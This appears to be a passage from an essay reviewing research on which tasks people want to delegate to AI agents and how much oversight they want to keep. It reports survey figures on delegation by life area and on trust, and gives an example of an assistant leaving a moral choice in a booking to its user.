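All the participants in Fell's study initially wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with permission, though some expected to allow it more independence later. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about a wider range of tasks. Each person was given nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

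The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. Concern about privacy had no separate association. If trust does lead people to delegate, Fell's finding is more worrying, because a design process that raises trust without improving accuracy could lead people to give an agent more authority than its accuracy justifies.

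Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would want the AI to do the task. In about 26% of the usable replies, people wanted the AI both to help them and to do some work itself. The researchers conclude that people often want to keep oversight or final authority, but only 8.8% of replies explicitly mentioned review, approval or a similar power. Others may have taken such a power for granted, since the question didn't ask about it directly.

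The survey had no separate category for moral decisions, which can arise in any of these tasks. People were most willing to delegate travel, which includes booking a train, but someone who delegates the booking may still want to decide on the carbon contribution. One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. An assistant could divide the train booking in the same way, choosing the seat and filling in the form but leaving the contribution to its user until it has predicted that choice reliably.
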